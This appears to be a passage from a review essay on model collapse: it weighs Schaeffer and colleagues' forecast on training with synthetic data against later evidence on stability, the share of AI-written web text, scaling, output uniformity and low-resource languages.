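An earlier stability result seemed to require a large share of real data. In *On the Stability of Iterative Retraining of Generative Models* (2023), Bertrand, Bose and colleagues proved that retraining is stable if λ(1 + Lε/α) < 1/2. Here λ is the ratio of synthetic to real data, ε measures how far the initial model is from the real distribution, and L and α describe the shape of the loss function. Even with a perfect initial model (ε = 0), this condition requires λ to be below one half, so more than two thirds of the data must be real.

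Schaeffer and colleagues point out that keeping the share of real data high enough is sufficient for stability but not necessary. When synthetic data is added to real data, the real share falls toward zero, yet the regression error stays bounded. The proof by Bertrand's team also covers only models that start from their predecessor's weights. The accumulation results have their own conditions, and some require that the output of synthetic data grow no faster than linearly.

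Kazdan and colleagues tested whether the number of real examples or their share of the dataset matters more by fine-tuning the smallest Gemma 2 model on many mixtures of real and synthetic examples. The number alone explained 59 per cent of the variation in loss, and the share alone explained 34 per cent. With 1,024 real examples or fewer, adding about 1,000 synthetic ones helped. With more real examples, adding synthetic ones almost always hurt, and a purely real dataset could beat a mixture with ten times as many real examples. A developer with that much real data therefore benefits from finding and removing the synthetic examples, as well as keeping the old data.

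Keeping the real data does not guarantee stability for every kind of model. In *When Models Don't Collapse*, Barzilai and Shamir (2025) studied repeated maximum likelihood estimation, which picks the parameters that make the training data most probable. For any sample size n, they constructed a family of distributions in which the first fit is almost certainly very good, but when n synthetic examples are added to the n real ones, the second fit fails with a probability that does not shrink as n grows. This happens because the family contains distributions with extremely narrow spikes, and an unlucky synthetic sample makes one of these look like the best fit. Nobody would choose such a family in practice, and the smoothness conditions in Dey and Donoho's proof are meant to exclude this sort of behaviour. But the example shows that guaranteeing stability when data accumulates requires some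 condition of this kind.

All of these results concern a single chain of models, whereas text on the web comes from many competing models. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (Wu, Zhou and Su, 2026) represents the models as a network, with an arrow from each model to every model that trains on its output. Sources of real data and models that no longer change have only outgoing arrows. By the paper's definition, a model has collapsed if its error is much larger than it would have been after training on the same amount of real data.

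They proved that the outcome depends on the paths through this network. A model can train only on synthetic data and remain stable, as long as its suppliers draw on reliable sources, directly or through others. But in one of their examples, a model learns from a reliable source and also from a second model that trains only on itself. The second model collapses and causes the first to collapse too. A developer would therefore need to know where a competitor's model got its data, which is harder to find out than the share of synthetic text in the developer's own training data.

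Vu and colleagues (2025), in *What happens when generative AI models train recursively on each others' outputs?*, studied the case where every model learns from all the others. According to Wu and colleagues' summary of the results, this exchange can make models better but also makes them more alike.

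## Which harms the paper expects from synthetic data

Schaeffer, Kazdan, Arulandu and Koyejo base their forecast on five trends in the pretraining of frontier models: computing power grows, datasets grow, data quality improves, synthetic data accumulates alongside real data, and the share of real data falls. Their March 2025 paper gives few measurements of these trends, and newer evidence supports some of them better than others.

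### The five conditions and newer evidence

The growth of computing power and datasets is the least disputed point. Schaeffer and colleagues illustrate it with Meta's Llama models. Meta trained the first version on about 2,000 graphics processors and 1.4 trillion tokens, the second on 4,000 and 2 trillion, and the third on 16,000 and 15 trillion. Schaeffer and colleagues accept that this growth must end eventually. But they take the total stock of text to be a quadrillion tokens, and 15 trillion is only 1.5 per cent of that.

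The expected rise in data quality is more doubtful, at least where it depends on newer models writing better text. Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, found that models with more than about 8 billion parameters did not necessarily write better training data than models of that size. Filtering can also remove rare material. Jarvis, Klein and colleagues (2026), in *The Stochastic Parrot in the Coal Mine*, describe a cleaned web dataset whose makers discarded any text containing one of 400 offensive words. This removed many slurs, but also writing in which marginalised groups had reclaimed those words.

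Developers also use synthetic data on purpose, which the five conditions don't cover. Kang and colleagues describe how Microsoft pretrained its Phi models on generated "textbooks". The Phi developers think this improves reasoning when adding more web text brings little benefit, but acknowledge that it can weaken a model's factual knowledge. Meta has described training models on synthetic reasoning data in a separate stage after pretraining.

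Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) measured the accumulation of synthetic data and the falling share of real data in *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, a large Pew Research Center study. They ran an AI detector on 490,000 English-language pages that Common Crawl had collected between January 2021 and July 2026. In the July 2026 sample, 10 per cent of pages showed significant signs of AI authorship. Among pages dated after the release of ChatGPT, the figure was 35 per cent. The share on .com sites rose from about 1 per cent in early 2022 to over 9 per cent in early 2026, but on .edu and .gov sites it was still only about 1 per cent.

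These figures are approximate. According to Pew Research Center, the detector scores each page from 0 (human) to 1 (AI), and the researchers counted every page that scored 0.2 or more, so the total includes human writing that AI had edited. The detector also flagged about 1 per cent of pages from before ChatGPT, most of them probably by mistake. Only 10 to 15 per cent of pages carry a publication date, and they are not a random sample. But Dolezal and colleagues, who used data from the Internet Archive, also found 35 per cent for newly published websites.

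The gap between Pew's figures of 10 per cent for the whole sample and 35 per cent for recent pages supports the assumption that data accumulate, since older human-written pages are still online and lower the overall share. It also helps to explain why estimates differ so much. Jarvis and colleagues cite an estimate that AI produced about 30 per cent of the internet as of 2025, which is close to Pew's figure for recent pages but three times its figure for the whole sample.

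If new pages kept their present mix of real and synthetic text and old pages stayed online, the synthetic share of all pages would rise towards 35 per cent and go no higher. But the synthetic share of new pages is still rising, so Schaeffer and colleagues were right to leave open whether real data will eventually become a vanishing fraction. The share in training sets may be quite different, because developers filter what they collect.

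### The forecast

Schaeffer and colleagues make three predictions:

- The population risk will not rise catastrophically or without limit.
- Models will lose some of the tails and modes of the real data, but nobody knows how many or how fast.
- Scaling laws may change. Synthetic data could relieve a shortage of training text, but each additional token might then improve a model less.

The first prediction follows from the accumulation results, such as the regression error that levels off below 1.65 times its initial value. The other two are much less specific. Schaeffer et al. make no prediction about hallucinated data, although they had named it as a particular danger for search companies. They also don't say whether they expect a small, stable rise in risk.

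Other researchers still hold the more pessimistic view. Xie and Hu (2026), in *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*, write that even a small proportion of synthetic data can cause collapse and that recovery is nearly impossible.

Frontier models have kept improving through 2026 while AI text has spread across the web. This counts against a catastrophic decline, but it can't show that synthetic text did no harm, because developers were also adding computing power and improving their methods. It is even weaker evidence about the tails of the distribution, which hardly affect average performance. Xie and Hu suggest watching for more direct signs, including fewer distinct word sequences and an early decline in performance on rare names and subjects.

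### How long total collapse would take

Schaeffer and colleagues also argue that the worst case is too far off to matter. They use a simple model from Shumailov's team, in which each generation copies the frequencies in a random sample of D items from the previous one. Eventually only one outcome is left, which Seddik and colleagues (2024) call total collapse in *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?*

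According to the position paper, the expected number of rounds before total collapse is proportional to D × H, where H is the Shannon entropy, −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ, and pᵢ is the initial share of outcome i. Entropy is higher when there are more outcomes and when their shares are more equal. For N equally common outcomes, it is ln N. Since D is around a quadrillion tokens and the entropy of text is large, the paper concludes that humanity could train trillions of models before noticing the onset of collapse.

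Population geneticists use the same process, the Wright–Fisher model, to describe how gene variants disappear by chance. For large D, the expected time until one variant remains is

−2D Σ (1 − pᵢ) ln(1 − pᵢ).

With two variants, 1 − p for one is p for the other, so the formula equals 2D × H and the position paper is right. With more variants, the two expressions differ. Each term −(1 − pᵢ) ln(1 − pᵢ) is at most pᵢ, and the shares pᵢ add up to 1, so the expected time is at most about 2D.

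| Equally common outcomes | Expected rounds | Rounds if 2D × H held generally |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.39D | 1.39D |
| 10 | 1.90D | 4.6D |
| 1,000 | 2.00D | 13.8D |
| 1,000,000 | 2.00D | 27.6D |

The limit exists because every item in a sample is a copy of an item in the previous sample. If we trace the copies back, their lines of descent merge, and after about 2D rounds on average they all lead to a single original item, regardless of how many kinds of item there were at the start. Schaeffer and colleagues report that simulations confirmed their formula, but it can't hold for large N.

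The correction does not change the conclusion about total collapse. With a quadrillion tokens, total collapse is still expected to take about two quadrillion rounds, and with Llama 3's 15 trillion tokens, 30 trillion rounds.

Their claim about the onset of collapse does not survive, because rare items start to disappear in the first round. Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024), in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, calculated how fast this happens. If a word occurs λ times in the original data and is rare relative to the whole, the probability that it survives k rounds is approximately

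1 − exp(−λgₖ),

where g₁ = 1 and each later value is gₖ = 1 − exp(−gₖ₋₁). This gives the following chances of survival:

| Occurrences in the original data | After 1 round | After 10 rounds | After 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63% | 16% | 2% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 82% | 18% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 86% |

The time it takes to forget a word is therefore roughly proportional to how often it occurred, and the size of the dataset hardly matters. Suresh and colleagues tested their bounds on simple language models that count short word sequences, with a million tokens per round, and found a close fit. Schaeffer and colleagues cite this work as showing exponential decay. The variance of a Gaussian does decay exponentially, but a rare word's chance of survival falls more slowly, roughly in proportion to 1/k.

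All these calculations assume that each model's output replaces the earlier data. If each model trains on a sample of accumulated data instead, the word may be missing from one model's sample but can still appear in a later one's. The position paper's time estimate therefore comes from a setup that Schaeffer et al. consider unrealistic and accept only for the sake of argument.

### Scaling with synthetic pretraining data

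Kang and colleagues tested the prediction about scaling laws by training more than 1,000 language models from scratch, with up to 3 billion parameters and 200 billion training tokens. They used a model with 7 billion parameters to produce three kinds of synthetic text: web pages rewritten in the style of Wikipedia, web pages rewritten as questions and answers, and new textbook chapters based only on keywords or outlines from the web. They trained on each kind alone and in mixtures with ordinary web text, and measured the loss on a varied collection of other English text.

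Rewritten text alone was no better than web text, but a mixture of one third rewritten text and two thirds web text reached the same loss 5 to 10 times faster when the data budget was large. Textbooks alone gave a notably higher loss. A mixture with one third textbooks became better than pure web text after about 20 billion tokens, while a mixture with two thirds remained worse.

They then fitted the curve L(D) = B/D^β + E, where D is the number of training tokens, L is the loss, E is the loss that remains however much data is added, and B and β describe how fast L approaches E. Curves fitted to runs of up to 100 billion tokens predicted the loss at 200 billion with an average error of 0.41 per cent. The researchers concluded that rewritten text causes no decline at any scale they could foresee, but that the mixtures with textbooks show patterns predicted by theories of model collapse.

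Synthetic data can thus improve or worsen scaling. Much of the difference is probably because a rewritten page keeps the content of a human page, while a generated textbook depends mostly on what the model already knows. The benefit may also be smaller in practice, because the comparison was with unfiltered web text and rewriting partly filters the text. High shares of synthetic data also worked less well for larger models, and the advantage of adding textbooks seemed to shrink as models grew.

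The experiment covers only one generation, since none of the models in the study trained on another's output. It therefore can't show whether the benefit would last if developers rewrote text that an earlier model had rewritten.

### Uniformity of model output

Schaeffer and colleagues urge researchers to turn from catastrophic scenarios to a loss of diversity that they believe is already happening. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang and colleagues, 2025), a prominent study published later that year, seemed to support them. Jiang and colleagues had 25 language models each answer a set of open-ended requests 50 times, then picked out the 50 most similar answers to each request. On average, these came from about eight different models, though all 50 could have come from one if every model had its own distinctive style. In the study's best-known example, the models wrote metaphors about time, and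 Jiang and colleagues reported just two main clusters of answers, "time is a river" and "time is a weaver".

*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026), co-written by three of the position paper's four authors, has since disputed this evidence. It repeated the metaphor test with 15 newer models. Rivers appeared in 80.5 per cent of the answers and weavers in 13.6 per cent, and the remaining comparisons used many different images. In the responses that the original team shared with Schaeffer and colleagues, rivers appeared in 90.2 per cent and weaving in only 3.3 per cent.

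Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues also questioned how Jiang and colleagues had measured similarity. The original study compared answers to the same request with answers to unrelated requests, which naturally have little in common. In a stricter comparison, using answers to the same request that express different ideas, between 20 and 32 per cent of pairs exceeded the similarity threshold of 0.8. The original pairs exceeded it two to three times as often, so some excess similarity remains. Nobody collected human answers for comparison, and they leave open whether the hivemind is real.

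Their criticism weakens the measurement more than the concern. They accept that an image appearing in 80 to 90 per cent of answers is a high concentration. Much of the variety they found comes from answers that listed several metaphors. Among answers that gave only one, rivers appeared in 85.1 per cent, and 26 of the 37 images never appeared. But they also found that different prompts make the output more varied, which suggests that the models can still produce the alternatives.

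Neither study tests whether synthetic training data caused the similarity. The models may resemble each other because developers trained them on largely the same human text or fine-tuned them in similar ways.

Similar models may be more vulnerable to model collapse, though. Hodel and West (2025), in *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*, divided a fixed amount of text among 1, 2, 4 or 16 copies of a small model. After each round, they pooled the models' output, shuffled it and divided it among the models again. A single model did best over the first few rounds, but over all ten rounds the group of four had the lowest average perplexity. Diversity still helped when a tenth of each round's data was real. In the main experiments, however, synthetic data replaced the real data entirely, which itself makes collapse more likely.

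*Data Pollination* (2026) reports a similar benefit from experiments with 320 language models that exchange data. If commercial models write as similarly as Jiang and colleagues believe, the web gets less of this benefit than one would expect from the number of competing companies.

### Objections to the forecast

Schaeffer and colleagues list several objections to their own paper. A critic might dispute the five conditions or the labels, or say that the paper neglects stages other than pretraining. They call these points valid but don't answer them in detail.

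Schaeffer et al. chose pretraining because earlier warnings were about it and because mistakes there are expensive. But developers use synthetic data most readily in later stages, such as training models to follow instructions, where human examples are scarce. The fact that nobody deletes the internet is less reassuring there, because much of the data never came from the internet. Developers can check some synthetic data, for instance by testing whether a generated program runs, but the paper's forecast does not cover these later stages.

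The paper also raises the argument that if society underestimates model collapse and lets people flood the web with poor synthetic text, the damage could hold back future progress, while too much caution might do little harm. It gives a partial reply earlier, which is that developers could set aside real data from the time when human writing was still plentiful, and the leading laboratories have already collected it. This protects those laboratories against the worst outcome, but not against a shortage of human writing about later events. It also doesn't help developers who have no such archive.

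### Low-resource languages and communities

Jarvis and colleagues make this last point central to their objection. They accept that fears of model collapse may be exaggerated for English, but argue that some low-resource communities already face conditions close to the worst case. They call a community low-resource if it has little data online or lacks the money and computing power to train large models.

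They give several reasons. Synthetic text can more easily overwhelm a small body of real text, and uncommon expressions disappear first. New human data are expensive, so such communities may have to use synthetic data to keep their languages represented at all. If AI makes writing cheap everywhere, the amount of synthetic text in a language may rise with the number of speakers, while the amount of human text online still rises with their wealth. The synthetic share would then be highest in poorer communities. This last step is a conjecture, and Pew's study can't test it because the study covers only English.

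A change in scaling would also hurt them more. In an example based on the regression model from Dohmatob's team, Jarvis and colleagues calculate that cutting the loss to a tenth takes 10 times as much data when all of it is real, but 100 times as much when 10 per cent is synthetic. This result depends on the assumed quality of the synthetic data.

They say that the estimate of "trillions of models" assumes more data than many languages have. The survival formula supports this for rare words. A word that makes up one in a million tokens occurs 15 million times in a dataset the size of Llama 3's, but only ten times in a collection of 10 million tokens. If each model trained only on its predecessor's output, the word would almost certainly survive a hundred rounds with the large dataset, but would have only an 18 per cent chance with the small one. Total collapse would take about 20 million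 rounds even with the small dataset.

Their own experiment is less convincing. They used GPT-2, an older and mainly English model, to measure the perplexity of sentences in several Latin-alphabet languages. English and French had lower perplexity than Indonesian and Albanian, which the researchers took to mean that Indonesian and Albanian are in the tail. When they added generated sentences, all the distributions moved towards lower perplexity and began to overlap, which they interpreted as a sign that collapse makes languages more alike.

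The description gives 15,000 original and 5,000 generated sentences in one place, but 16,000 and 2,000 in another. The effect was largest for Swedish and Polish, although both have far more text online than Albanian, so it did not simply follow the scarcity of data. Lower perplexity means the generated sentences were easier for GPT-2 to predict, but it doesn't show that a model trained on them would be worse at the language. Jarvis and colleagues call the result preliminary and present it only as support for their position.

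Schaeffer et al. also consider reasons for optimism. People usually tell a multilingual model which language to write in, and this may stop it from drifting towards the dominant languages. Languages can also become more regular and easier to learn as people pass them from one generation to the next, although they can lose expressiveness too.

The disagreement with the position paper is therefore mostly about who is at risk. Schaeffer and colleagues themselves expect the loss of diversity to fall disproportionately on subgroups, and Jarvis and colleagues quote them on this point. A related position paper, *Losing our Tail, Again*, extends the concern to machine translation, which could erode grammatical features and cultural nuance in many languages.

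The archives of human text that protect the leading laboratories are mainly in widely used languages. Jarvis and colleagues want governments and universities to build collections of text guaranteed to be human-written in other languages, because the existing collections would be too small to preserve those languages if model collapse became serious.
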